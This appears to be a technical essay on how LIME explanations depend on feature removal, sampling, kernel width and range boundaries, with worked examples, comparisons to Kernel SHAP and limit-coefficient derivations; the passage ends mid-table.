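Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". Superpixels explain this model poorly, and the way they fail depends on what replaces a hidden patch. Filling the patch with the average colour leaves it sepia, so every coefficient would be near zero. With grey, each patch might get a small positive weight because each contributes some of the tint. A reader would then see evidence spread over the whole picture and could not tell that colour was the reason.

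If one entry of the mask stood for the tint of the whole picture, switching it off would restore neutral colours and reveal the model's rule. *Hide and Seek* (2026) includes a replacement of this type, a hue shift that changes a region's colour but keeps its structure. It also uses blur, black and a fixed average colour, and chooses among the four to suit the concept under test. But someone has to think of colour as a possible reason before LIME can test it.

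### Removing words from a text

Text is easier to take apart because most text classifiers accept inputs of any length, so LIME can actually delete a word. The parts are the distinct words of the text. If a word occurs several times, the package by default deletes all its occurrences together and gives them one coefficient.

Treating all occurrences of a word as one part, as the default does, can merge opposite effects. In the review "not bad at first, but not good by the end", deleting the first "not" makes the text more negative, and deleting the second makes it more positive. The default removes both together and gives "not" a single coefficient. Users can instead treat each word position as a separate part, which gives each "not" its own coefficient but makes the explanation of a long text much longer.

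When the parts are word positions, the package replaces each removed word with a placeholder, "UNKWORDZ". The placeholder keeps the remaining words in their places, whereas deletion brings together words that were apart. For example, deleting "only" from "not only good" leaves "not good", which has nearly the opposite meaning. But the placeholder may never have appeared in the classifier's training data, in which case its effect on the output is as hard to predict as that of a black patch.

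Another option is to substitute a different word. The survey by Knab and colleagues describes SS-LIME, which picks words with similar meanings so that the altered text still makes sense. But close synonyms have the same problem as the average colour. Replacing "terrible" with "awful" hardly changes a review, so "terrible" would get a coefficient near zero however much the classifier relied on it. A language model that fills the gap from context would produce a wider range of words. In "the film was terrible", it might produce "good", "long" or "terrible" again, and the coefficient would then compare "terrible" with that mixture of words.

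Sokol and Flach point out that the explanation lacks information about word order, and none of these replacements restores it. The black box still receives the remaining words in their original order, but the surrogate receives only a list of which words are present. LIME also never rearranges words, so it cannot show whether a classifier distinguishes "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

Sokol and Flach suggest using groups of words as parts. In the review "not bad", the classifier gave 0.8 for the phrase and 0.5 for an empty text. With the phrase as a single part, its coefficient is 0.3, and the surrogate reproduces both outputs exactly. However, the explanation no longer shows the separate effects of "not" and "bad", and someone has to decide which words belong together.

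### Turning numbers into ranges

A table of ages and incomes is already readable, but a number has no natural "off" value, since an age of zero doesn't mean the age is missing. LIME's package therefore divides each numeric feature at its quartiles into four ranges, each holding about a quarter of the training data, and counts a number as "on" if it falls in the same range as the instance's value. For a categorical feature such as occupation, "on" means the same category as the instance. If the instance is a nurse, the coefficient compares nurses with a mixture of all other occupations, in proportion to their frequency in the training data.

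Sokol and Flach identify two losses of information here. First, all values within a range become the same, so if one age range runs from 25 to 40, LIME does not distinguish a 26-year-old from a 39-year-old. Second, all the other ranges merge into one, so an 18-year-old and an 80-year-old both count as "not 25 to 40".

Merging ranges can hide a strong effect. Suppose a model's predicted risk in the four age ranges, from youngest to oldest, is 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.7. For someone in the second range, the prediction is 0.4, and the average over the other three ranges is also (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.7)/3 = 0.4. With equal weights and no other features, the coefficient for age is therefore zero, even though the risk rises sevenfold from the youngest range to the oldest. For someone in the oldest range, the coefficient is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

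The merging also adds noise. For an image with a fixed fill colour, each mask produces exactly one altered image, but in a table one mask covers many different rows, and the black box may give each a different output. The surrogate has to predict the same value for all of these rows, so it cannot fit the differences however many samples it has.

Quartiles depend only on how the data are spread out, so a boundary at 40 may not fall where the model's predictions change. Sokol and Flach recommend placing the boundaries with a decision tree, which splits the data where the outputs differ most. On a set of house prices, a tree needed 80 regions to separate high from low values better than quartiles did with 441. On a diabetes dataset, it needed 224 regions to do better than quartiles did with 428. Some of this advantage arose because the trees were built using the values they were scored on, while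 the quartiles were not. The test also used the true values in the data rather than a black box's predictions.

The package's "entropy" option places boundaries with a tree, but it fits the tree to labels for the whole training set, not to the black box's behaviour near the instance. Users can also turn the ranges off, so that the surrogate works with the numbers themselves and each coefficient is a slope. This keeps the difference between 26 and 39, but a single slope cannot describe a risk that is high for the young and the old and low in between.

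## Choosing the neighbourhood: sampling, distance and kernel width

LIME makes an explanation local through the altered copies it samples and the weight it gives each copy. In principle, either would be enough. Suppose LIME flips a coin to decide whether to keep each word of a text, and halves a sample's weight for every word it deletes. With enough samples, it would get the same coefficients by keeping each word with probability 2/3 and weighting all samples equally. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) prove in *s-LIME* that a suitable sampler can always replace the weighting kernel.

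In practice, narrowing the kernel cannot replace sampling close to the instance, because the kernel only reweights samples already drawn. In a table with ten numeric columns, each cut into four ranges, a randomly drawn row has a 1 in 4¹⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of falling in the same range as the instance in every column. Among LIME's 5,000 samples, the only such row will almost always be the instance itself, which the package adds to the set.

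Turning the ranges off does not solve this, because the package then draws each column's values from a normal curve centred on the column's training average, unless the user chooses to centre it on the instance. For a person whose age is three standard deviations above average, only about 2% of the samples have an age within one standard deviation of theirs.

### The default kernel widths

The LIME documentation lists a different default kernel width (σ) for each type of data. The last two columns of the table give the weights calculated with the package's formula, exp(−D²/2σ²).

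| Data | Distance between masks | Default width | Weight with half the parts off | Weight with nine tenths off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | Euclidean (straight-line) | 0.75 × √(number of columns) | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Images | cosine | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Text | cosine, multiplied by 100 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

The kernel widths for images and text are effectively the same, because the text code multiplies the distance by 100. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) therefore gives the text default as 0.25.

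LIME's default neighbourhood for tabular data is hardly local. A row that falls in none of the same feature ranges as the instance gets a weight of 0.41, and a typical row, which shares a quarter of the ranges, gets 0.51. The explanation therefore depends heavily on the black box's predictions for rows that have little in common with the instance.

A copy of the package's source code, Hugging Face's *lime tabular*, shows that the default kernel width is 0.75 × √columns. Published accounts differ from this and from one another. Garreau and von Luxburg give √(0.75 × columns), their earlier paper *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) gives 0.75 × columns, and Gaudel and colleagues give 0.75. For ten columns, the actual default is 2.37, whereas the published versions give 2.74, 7.5 and 0.75. A row that shares none of the instance's ranges would have a weight of 0.41 under the actual default, and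 0.51, 0.91 and 0.0001 under the others. Setting the width to 0.75 therefore produces a very different neighbourhood from the default.

The R version uses yet another kernel width, the square root of the number of features without the 0.75 factor, according to SLDS LMU's *LIME and Neighborhood*, a book chapter from the University of Munich.

The effect of a kernel width also depends on the distance measure. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) use Euclidean distance between the masks and calculate that an image with 10 of its 20 superpixels hidden has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰ at the default width of 0.25. With cosine distance, the LIME package's default, the same image has a weight of 0.50.

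### Narrower kernels in the two-word example

For the review "not bad", the black box gave 0.8 for the full text, 0.1 for "bad", 0.4 for "not" and 0.5 for an empty text. A very wide kernel weights these four texts almost equally. With equal weights, the surrogate's coefficients were 0.30 for "not" and 0 for "bad".

Now let each removed word multiply a sample's weight by 0.5. The full phrase has weight 1, each single word 0.5, and the empty text 0.25. The coefficient of a word is still the average output with the word minus the average output without it, but the averages are now weighted:

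not: (1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4)/1.5 − (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5)/0.75 = 0.67 − 0.23 = 0.43

bad: (1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1)/1.5 − (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.5)/0.75 = 0.57 − 0.43 = 0.13

If we replace the factor 0.5 with any factor q, the coefficients are (0.7 − 0.1q)/(1 + q) for "not" and (0.4 − 0.4q)/(1 + q) for "bad". A narrower kernel gives a smaller q.

| Factor per removed word | "not" | "bad" | g for "not bad" (f = 0.8) | g for empty text (f = 0.5) |
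|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.79 | −0.16 |
| approaching 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.80 | −0.30 |

As the factor approaches zero, each word's coefficient approaches the drop in output from deleting that word alone. Deleting "not" lowers the output from 0.8 to 0.1, and deleting "bad" lowers it from 0.8 to 0.4, so the coefficients approach 0.7 and 0.4. In the limit, the surrogate is exact for the full phrase and for each single deletion, but it predicts a negative probability for the empty text.

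"Bad" therefore has no importance under one kernel and more than half the importance of "not" under another, although the black box and the phrase are the same. Neither result is an error, because the wide kernel measures a word's average effect, with and without the other word beside it, while the narrow one measures its effect in this phrase. In other cases the sign of a coefficient changes with the width, and ELI5's developers, whose Python library also includes LIME, warn that neighbourhoods of different sizes can give opposite explanations.

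### When the kernel is too narrow

Although LIME is meant to be local, the kernel should not always be as narrow as possible. A very narrow kernel works for two words because LIME can query all four masks. With 20 superpixels and a coin flip to decide whether each is hidden, only about one sample in 50,000 has at most one superpixel hidden, so a typical run of 1,000 samples has none apart from the original image. A very narrow kernel then puts almost all the weight on the original image, and LIME cannot estimate slopes from a single point.

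Gaudel and colleagues varied the kernel width when explaining a random forest trained on a dataset of wines. At a width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero. Between widths of 0.75 and 100, the ranking of the features changed. They attribute the zeros to a lack of samples with any real weight.

Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, identify a second cause, the ridge penalty, which outweighs the data when the sample weights are close to zero. They recommend dropping it. They argue that ridge regression is useful when the data are noisy, and that here there is no noise because every output comes straight from the black box. Their argument is sound when the surrogate uses raw feature values, but not when it uses ranges of values, which reintroduce noise.

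s-LIME, a method by Gaudel and colleagues, changes LIME's sampler so that all samples lie at a distance that matches the kernel width, and gives them equal weight. For tables, it adds a small random amount to each of the instance's values. For images, it partly fades each superpixel towards black instead of blacking it out, so with a width of 0.1 every superpixel keeps at least 90% of its original brightness. As the width shrinks, the coefficients approach the gradient, which is the rate at which the model's output changes with small changes to each value or superpixel. The method doesn't work for text, because a word can't be partly removed.

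The s-LIME paper tested whether explanations found the features that a model really uses, using models simple enough that these features are known. For a logistic regression on the COMPAS data, s-LIME found all of them and LIME found 52% on average. For a decision tree on the same data, the two methods did about equally well, at 66% and 65%. A tree's output is flat except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and a very local explanation usually gives no weight to any feature.

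The surrogate's R² also improved for most of the smooth models, for example from 0.55 to 0.84 for the image network AlexNet on small photographs. This is weaker evidence, since R² measures the fit only within the chosen neighbourhood, and a smaller neighbourhood is easier to fit. In the same experiments, the widths with the best R² for three inputs to one neural network were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02, so no single default can be right.

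### OptiLIME's search for a width

Visani and colleagues treat the kernel width as a compromise between fit and stability. A straight line fits a narrow neighbourhood better, but its slope is harder to estimate from points that are close together, so the coefficients vary more between runs. When they explained a curve with one input at many widths, R² fell and their stability index rose as the width grew. The index measures how often repeated runs give statistically equal coefficients.

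OptiLIME asks the user for the lowest acceptable R² and looks for the widest kernel that achieves it. It gives each width a score:

- if R² is at or below the target, the score is R²;
- if R² is above the target, the score is 2 × target − R².

With a target R² of 0.9, a width that gives an R² of 0.85 scores 0.85, and one that gives 0.97 scores 0.83. The highest possible score is 0.9, when R² equals the target. The search starts with some random widths, then uses Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the scores so far to choose the next width. On the one-input curve, the search settled near 0.3. This corresponds to about 0.39 in the Python package, because Visani and colleagues divide the squared distance by the width rather than the width squared.

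The OptiLIME paper also applies the method to a model that uses 79 features from the health records of 14,407 Americans to predict the risk of death over twenty years. With a target of 0.9, one more year of age added 3.56 points to the predicted risk of a 65-year-old and 0.79 to that of a 49-year-old. The explanation for the younger person was less stable. It also needed a slightly narrower kernel, probably because the model curves more sharply there. Each search took about two minutes on a laptop.

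OptiLIME lets the user set a target R² instead of a kernel width. Both choices are arbitrary, but an R² of 0.9 is easy to interpret, while few people know whether a kernel width of 2.37 is suitable. Two explanations with the same R² can still cover neighbourhoods of different sizes, so a reader comparing their coefficients should also see their kernel widths.

The method also relies on R² falling steadily as the kernel widens. Visani and colleagues checked this only on the curve with one input, where random samples easily cover the whole range. On the wine data, Gaudel and colleagues found that very narrow kernels gave poor fits. If R² first rises and then falls, two widths may meet the target, and the search could return the narrower, less stable one. *Green LIME* (2025), which uses experimental design theory to choose the samples, describes the question of a reasonable kernel width as still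 under discussion.

### Samples unlike any real input

The distance and kernel width apply only to the samples LIME draws, and many of these could never occur in real data. For tabular data, LIME draws each column independently. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that even if two columns are highly correlated in the training data, the samples do not preserve that correlation.

Suppose a table lists people's height in both centimetres and inches. In real rows, the two values always fall in the same quarter of the data. LIME picks a quarter for each column separately, so the two heights contradict each other in three quarters of its samples. The surrogate then has to fit the black box's outputs for these impossible rows. According to the copy of the project on uithub, LIME's developers would like to improve sampling for tables, including through "some form of conditional sampling" (drawing one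 column in a way that depends on the others).

Rahnama and Boström (2019), in *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, tested whether LIME's perturbed samples resemble real data, using text and images. For each of 717 newsgroup posts, they compared the perturbed samples with the same number of real training posts, chosen for their similarity to the post. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the two sets came from the same distribution for 681 posts with 5 samples per set, and for all 717 with 20. The black box's outputs on the two sets also differed significantly for 515 posts with 20 samples per set, and for all but one with 100. For all 188 photographs tested, both the samples and the outputs differed significantly with 50 samples per set.

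These figures confirm that LIME's samples differ from real data, but almost any local method would fail the same tests. Even if each copy reads naturally, twenty shortened copies of one post share a vocabulary and a subject in a way that twenty different posts do not. The photograph tests used random pictures from the predicted class for comparison, which makes a difference even more certain. Larger samples also make any difference easier to detect, so a rejection rate of 100% shows that a difference exists but not that it is large. More importantly, Rahnama and Boström found that larger differences were associated with poorer surrogates only in some cases.

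### Samplers that learn from the data

The simplest remedy is to fit the surrogate on real training rows near the instance, as the variant DLIME does. Visani and colleagues object that the surrogate may then describe the black box badly where there are few training rows. Shankaranarayana and Runje (2019), in *ALIME*, add that the black box may have memorised its training data, so its outputs on those rows may be a poor guide to its behaviour on new inputs.

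ALIME therefore still samples at random but measures distance differently. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from it. Training the network on real data forces the code to capture regularities such as the link between the two heights. ALIME draws a large pool of random samples once and converts them and the instance into codes. It then keeps the samples whose codes are nearest to the instance's and weights them by distance.

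Shankaranarayana and Runje compared ALIME with LIME on three medical datasets of 155 to 699 patients. ALIME's surrogates had a higher R² and a smaller error at the instance being explained, and their coefficients varied less over ten runs on a randomly chosen patient. It isn't clear that the autoencoder caused these improvements, because ALIME also discards all but the nearest samples, which gives it a smaller neighbourhood, and they did not test that step with an ordinary distance. The autoencoder also doesn't make the samples more realistic. ALIME still draws them from independent normal distributions, and an impossible patient can have a code close to a real one's.

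*MeLIME* (2020) changes the samples themselves, with a choice of four generators:

- Kernel density estimation places a small bell curve on every training row and draws from the sum of the curves, so samples stay close to real rows.
- A second version first compresses the table to a few dimensions with principal component analysis, because density estimates work badly with many columns.
- A variational autoencoder, a type of autoencoder that can generate new data, decodes samples from its space of codes. This suits images.
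- For text, the generator uses word2vec, which represents words as lists of numbers so that words used in similar contexts have similar numbers.

The first generator would produce people whose two heights nearly agree. The user then depends on a second model, and the samples will lack any pattern the generator failed to learn. The word2vec generator may also run into the problem with close synonyms.

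*Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (2020) includes a variant of LIME that draws samples and measures distance in a latent space, then decodes each sample before querying the black box. Its explanations refer to attributes that users have annotated rather than superpixels.

Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, explains the outputs of language models and image editors by altering their prompts. She weights each altered prompt by how far its meaning has moved from the original, measured with a Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another. The surrogate then predicts how much the output changes in meaning. Her distance fixes a weakness of LIME's distance for text, which counts deleted words and so treats deleting "the" the same as deleting "snowing". But it relies on how another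 model represents meaning, and the system under study may represent it differently.

### Sampling around the decision boundary

All these methods centre the neighbourhood on the instance. If the black box is very confident there, its output may hardly change nearby. Suppose it approves every loan applicant with an income above 50,000 and rejects everyone else, and the applicant earns 90,000. A surrogate fitted only to incomes between 80,000 and 100,000 gives income a coefficient of zero, although income alone decides the outcome.

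In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018), Laugel and colleagues suggest moving the centre of the sampling region. Their LocalSurrogate method uses an algorithm called Growing Spheres to search outwards from the instance until it finds one of the nearest inputs that the black box puts in the other class. It then draws samples evenly from a sphere around that point and fits the surrogate to them. For the loan applicant, the sphere would lie around an income of 50,000, where the black box's decision changes from rejection to approval.

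The resulting explanation describes what separates the instance from the other class, rather than how the output responds to small changes in the instance. An applicant who wants to know how to reverse a decision may find this more useful. However, the nearest boundary may be one of several, and the sphere's radius is another setting to choose. Sampling evenly from a sphere also ignores correlations between features, as LIME's sampling does.

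### The case for unrealistic inputs

There is a serious argument that explanations need unrealistic samples. Suppose the black box uses height in centimetres and ignores height in inches. When LIME's samples contain contradictory heights, the output depends only on the centimetres, so the regression gives that column all the weight, apart from sampling noise. On realistic samples, the two columns always agree, so the regression cannot separate their effects. With a ridge penalty, it splits the weight equally between them, wrongly implying that the model uses inches.

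This is harmless for heights. But if the columns were income and ethnicity, and the two were closely correlated, realistic samples could make a lender's model appear to use ethnicity when it doesn't, or halve the apparent role of ethnicity in a model that does use it.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) presents the two approaches as different definitions of an absent feature. The marginal definition fills in absent features from a reference distribution, regardless of the features that remain. The conditional definition fills them in with values that fit the remaining features. The two definitions agree only if the features are independent. The marginal version amounts to an intervention on the model's inputs, while the conditional version stays close to real data but requires estimates of how every feature depends on the others.

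The marginal approach is usually better for an auditor who wants to know which columns a model uses, because only it can separate correlated columns. But it can produce contradictory inputs that the black box was never trained to handle. A network's outputs on these inputs may be accidental, and an explanation built on them may describe behaviour that no real person will ever encounter. A model's owner can even build the model to behave differently on unrealistic samples, so that it looks harmless in LIME's explanations.

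Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions, and that researchers should publish these with the result. For LIME, they include the choices of sampler, replacement values, distance measure and kernel width.

### Kernel SHAP uses the same regression

Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP that works on any black box, shows how much depends on the weights. It switches parts on and off, queries the black box and fits a linear surrogate by weighted least squares, just as LIME does. Tan and colleagues list only two differences: Kernel SHAP has no penalty, and it uses another formula for the weights. Garreau and von Luxburg add that for tables it doesn't cut the columns into ranges. If a sample keeps k of d parts, its weight is

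π(k) = (d − 1) / [C(d, k) × k × (d − k)]

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k parts from d. For ten words, the weights compare with LIME's text default as follows. Only the ratios within a column matter.

| Words kept out of ten | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.91 | 0.0125 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.0014 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.0125 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.1 |

LIME's weights fall as more words are removed, whereas Kernel SHAP's fall and then rise again. For a ten-word text, Kernel SHAP gives a sample with one word left the same weight as a sample with one word missing, and 70 times the weight of a sample with half its words. These weights therefore don't define a neighbourhood of the instance in any ordinary sense. Kernel SHAP uses them because they make each coefficient equal to the word's Shapley value, which is the average effect of adding that word across every possible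 order of adding the words.

When k is 0 or d, the formula divides by zero, so the weight is treated as infinite. This forces the surrogate to match the black box exactly on the full input and on the input with everything switched off. The coefficients therefore always add up to the difference between those two outputs, whereas LIME's need not.

For "not bad", the exact matches fix the intercept at 0.5 and make the two coefficients add up to 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The single-word texts, which have equal weights, determine how this sum is divided, giving 0.30 to "not" and 0 to "bad". LIME with equal weights found the same coefficients. The two methods always agree when there are two parts, but generally differ when there are three or more. The zero for "bad" is the average of two opposite effects. Adding "bad" to an empty text lowers the output by 0.40, and adding it to "not" raises it by 0.40.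 The zero therefore doesn't predict the effect of deleting "bad" from this review, which would lower the output by 0.40.

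## What LIME's coefficients converge to on tabular data

If a user fixes LIME's ranges, sampler and kernel width and keeps adding samples, the coefficients approach fixed values, called the limit explanation. These values depend only on the black box, the instance and the settings, so they are free of the random noise in a single run. They can also be used to test LIME on models simple enough for a person to explain unaided.

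Garreau and von Luxburg calculated the limit of LIME's coefficients on tabular data in two papers. *Explaining the Explainer* covers linear black boxes and a modified version of LIME. Their longer analysis, revised in 2022, covers almost any black box and the package's default procedure, except for the ridge penalty and the column-selection step.

### From a regression to a difference between averages

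Weighted least squares has an exact solution. Let Z be a matrix with one row per sample, containing the sample's mask and a 1 for the intercept. Let W hold the weights on its diagonal, and let y list the black box's outputs. The coefficients are then

β̂ = (ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ ZᵀWy

Dividing both ZᵀWZ and ZᵀWy by the number of samples leaves β̂ unchanged and turns every entry into an average over the samples. LIME draws its samples independently, so each average approaches its expected value as the number of samples grows. The coefficients therefore approach the solution computed from these expected values.

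LIME's sampler makes these expected values easy to calculate. If each column has p ranges, a sample falls in the instance's range with probability 1/p. When it does, the column leaves the sample's weight unchanged. Otherwise the column multiplies the weight by exp(−1/(2ν²)), where ν is the kernel width (σ will stand for a standard deviation here). On average, each column multiplies the weight by

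c = 1/p + (1 − 1/p) exp(−1/(2ν²))

With d columns, the average weight is cᵈ. The limit coefficient of column j is

β_j = [p²c² E(π z′_j f(z)) − pc E(π f(z))] / [cᵈ (pc − 1)]

where π is the weight of sample z, z′_j is its mask entry for column j, and E is the average over all the samples LIME might draw.

The formula is easier to read when the kernel is very wide. Every weight is then close to 1, c is close to 1, and the coefficient becomes

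β_j = p/(p − 1) × (E[f(z) given z_j in the instance's range] − E[f(z)])

With the default four ranges, the coefficient is 4/3 of the amount by which the average prediction rises above the overall average when column j stays in the instance's range. The factor of 4/3 arises because the overall average includes the samples in that range. Equivalently, the coefficient is the average prediction with column j inside the range minus the average with it outside. This difference equals the coefficient at any kernel width, as long as both averages use LIME's weights. The same rule gave the coefficients of the two words in "not bad".

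Each coefficient has this simple form because LIME samples the columns independently. For the same reason, a column's limit coefficient doesn't depend on which other columns the surrogate includes. If the package selects 10 of 30 columns, the selection affects which coefficients the user sees but not their limit values.

### Adding models, unused columns and linear models

If a black box is the sum of two models, its limit explanation is the sum of the two models' limit explanations, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. For example, the limit explanation of a random forest that averages 200 trees is the average of the trees' 200 limit explanations. Small changes to a model also change its limit explanation only slightly. If the predictions of two black boxes never differ by more than 0.01, their corresponding limit coefficients differ by at most 0.02.

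*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) reports an experiment that fits this result. Patel trained a random forest on US census data to predict whether a person earns over $50,000. He then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of its bin and passed the data to the unchanged forest. He used 3, 5 or 10 bins, placed in two ways, for a total of six conditions. The median change in the predicted probability was at most 0.0052. The typical change in LIME's coefficient for age exceeded the typical difference between two runs on the original data in only two conditions, both with three bins. Patel had turned off LIME's own ranges, but explanations add up in that case too.

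A column that the black box does not use has a limit coefficient of zero. Moving it in or out of the instance's range has no effect on the other columns, so the two averages are equal. Garreau and von Luxburg checked this with a smooth non-linear model of wine quality that did not use six of its columns, and those six had coefficients of zero apart from sampling noise. A column that the model does use can also have a limit coefficient of zero.

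For a linear black box, each limit coefficient is proportional to the model's own:

β_j = λ_j × (mean of column j in the instance's range − its mean over the other ranges)

Here λ_j is the model's coefficient for column j, and the other ranges are weighted equally. Kernel SHAP gives λ_j × (x_j − mean of column j). With four ranges, LIME's value is therefore about 4/3 of what Kernel SHAP would give if x_j were the average value in its range.

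The bracket in this formula differs between columns and between instances, so even the relative sizes of the coefficients can mislead. In an experiment in *Explaining the Explainer*, the black box was f = 10z₁ − 10z₂, and the modified LIME gave coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1. The model responds equally strongly to both columns, but a reader would conclude that one matters almost three times as much. The paper advises against paying much attention to the size of the coefficients.

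The linear result also does not usually apply to logistic regression. LIME normally explains a classifier's probabilities, and a logistic regression's probabilities are not linear in its inputs.

### How the number of ranges can erase a feature

Suppose the black box is f = 2x, the training data are spread evenly between −10 and 10, and the instance is x = 1. With four ranges, the instance lies between 0 and 5, where the average prediction is 5. The averages in the other three ranges are −15, −5 and 15, which average −1.67. The coefficient is 5 − (−1.67) = 6.67.

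With five ranges, the instance lies between −2 and 2, where the average prediction is 0. The average predictions in the other four ranges are −16, −8, 8 and 16, which also average 0. The coefficient is therefore 0, and it would still be 0 if the model were f = 2,000x.

Garreau and von Luxburg showed this cancellation with a linear model on ten columns. Over 100 runs of 5,000 samples each, changing the number of ranges from four to five moved every coefficient close to zero. They had chosen evenly spread data and an instance near the middle of every column, so most real explanations won't lose all their coefficients at once. But a single column's coefficient can still fall to zero whenever the average of the instance's range matches the average of the others.

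This can also happen with the default four ranges if the data are skewed. Waiting times often follow an exponential distribution, with many short waits and a few long ones. The mean of the third quarter of such data is exactly the mean of the whole column, so LIME's coefficient for a linear model would be zero for anyone in that quarter. In the package it would be only close to zero, because the package draws the values in each range from a truncated bell curve instead of the data.

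Sokol and Flach solved the regression for a table with two columns and found that the coefficients depend on the number of samples in each region and the average prediction there. They conclude that the most important boundaries are the two on either side of the instance, since the surrogate merges all the other ranges. They also warn that shifting boundaries can produce opposing explanations. In the example above, if the instance's range ran from −5 to 2 and the samples followed the data, the coefficient would be −4.6. A reader would take x = 1 as evidence for a lower output, even though the model's output rises with x everywhere.

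A user can check for cancellation by rerunning LIME with a different number of ranges. If a coefficient appears or disappears, its value depends on the range boundaries as well as the model.

### One explanation for every instance in a box

The ranges of all the columns divide a table into boxes. LIME draws the same kind of samples for every instance in a box and gives them the same masks and weights, so these instances all have the same limit explanation. When Garreau and von Luxburg compared instances from one box using a model of the wine data, the explanations differed only by sampling noise.

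The output of the black-box model f can vary a lot within a box. For f(x) = 2x with four ranges, every instance between 0 and 5 gets the coefficient 6.67. The intercept is −1.67, so the surrogate predicts −1.67 + 6.67 = 5 for all of them, while f runs from 0 to 10. At x = 1, f is 2, so the surrogate's prediction is too high by 3.

More samples do not remove this error. *Explaining the Explainer* proves that, for linear black boxes, the surrogate's error at the instance generally stays away from zero. In 100 repeated runs, the errors clustered around a nonzero value. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) found something similar on real data. By that paper's own error measure, LIME did no better with 100,000 samples than with 500 on two of four benchmarks, and two rival methods using 100 samples beat LIME with 100,000 on all four. The paper attributes this to LIME violating a constraint,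 which collecting more data cannot fix.

The explanation is very stable inside a box but can jump at its edge. In the same example, the coefficient is 6.67 at x = 4.9 and 20 at x = 5.1. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that such jumps may explain why Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found in 2018 that LIME's explanations could differ greatly between very similar inputs. Narrower ranges make the boxes smaller but create more edges.

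### Kernel width and interactions between columns

With the default weights, the kernel width has no effect on the limit coefficients for a linear model, or for any other additive model, in which each column contributes separately to the output. The kernel width changes how much the other columns' ranges count, but in an additive model their contributions cancel when one average is subtracted from the other.

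If a limit coefficient changes with the kernel width, then, the model must combine columns. Suppose a loan model uses only age and income, with four ranges each. For people in the applicant's income range, being in the applicant's age range raises the score by 0.2, and for everyone else it lowers the score by 0.1. With q = exp(−1/(2ν²)), the coefficient for age is

(0.2 − 0.3q) / (1 + 3q)

The coefficient for age is close to 0.2 for a very narrow kernel and −0.025 for a very wide one, and it changes sign at a width of 1.11. The package's default for two columns is 1.06, so with a slightly wider kernel, the applicant's age would count against them instead of in their favour. These numbers are invented, but Garreau and von Luxburg show a coefficient changing sign in this way for a model trained on the wine data. *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports that small changes in kernel width could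 also alter LIME's coefficients considerably on German credit data with 20 columns. Random noise and the ridge penalty can move coefficients too, so a change doesn't prove an interaction.

As the kernel width approaches zero, Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for the coefficient of column j approaches the average prediction in the instance's box minus the average prediction for samples in which only column j has left its range. This difference is usually not zero, although they write that every coefficient approaches zero and their plots show this. The zeros in the plots probably come from the ridge penalty, which their experiments included and their formula leaves out.

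They recommend wide kernels, partly to avoid these zeros and the sign changes, and consider the default satisfactory. But a wide kernel makes the explanation hardly local. In a simulation in *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024), narrower kernels more clearly recovered a pattern in which one variable's effect depended on another.

Measuring how well a surrogate fits may not settle which sampling method to use. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) found that changing the sampling method could change the coefficients and their ranking without a comparable change in how well the surrogate predicted the black box on new samples. When a model has interactions between features, two surrogates can describe different aspects of it about equally well.

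### The feature that disappears at a width of 0.53

*Explaining the Explainer* shows that the choice of kernel width can make LIME miss a column the model uses. The black box is again f = 10z₁ − 10z₂, in a table with ten columns. At a kernel width of 1, LIME gives each of the first two columns a clearly nonzero coefficient. At 0.53, the coefficient of the second column drops to zero, although the model is linear and depends on that column as much as on the first.

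The reason lies in the weights. This version of LIME still fits the surrogate to masks, but it weights each sample by its true distance from the instance. If the data in a column follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the weighted samples also follow a bell curve, centred on

(ν²μ + σ²x) / (ν² + σ²)

As the kernel narrows, this centre moves from the mean of the data towards the instance. On the way, it may pass the midpoint m of the instance's range. At that moment the samples inside and outside the range have the same average, so a linear model's coefficient is zero. It has opposite signs just before and just after. The critical width is given by

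ν² = σ² (x − m) / (m − μ)

and it exists only if m lies between μ and x. Take a column with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an instance at 0.432. Its range runs from 0 to 0.674 and has its midpoint at 0.337, so the coefficient vanishes at a width of 0.53.

The package's default weights cannot have this effect. They depend only on the masks, so a column lowers a sample's weight by the same factor whether its value is just outside the instance's range or far away. The kernel can change the total weight of the outside samples, but not their average value in that column. Garreau and von Luxburg attribute the difference mainly to the earlier paper's assumption of one mean and one standard deviation for the whole column. But in their later formula for linear models, the kernel width drops out regardless of the means, which suggests that the distance measure is the cause.

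### Artefacts in trees

A decision tree divides the feature space into rectangles and predicts a constant in each. LIME's explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations, so it's enough to study a model that predicts 1 in one rectangle and 0 everywhere else. Suppose there are two columns, each split into four ranges, and the rectangle fills one of the 16 resulting boxes. At the default kernel width of 1.06, the formula gives the following limit coefficients.

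| Position of the instance | Prediction | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
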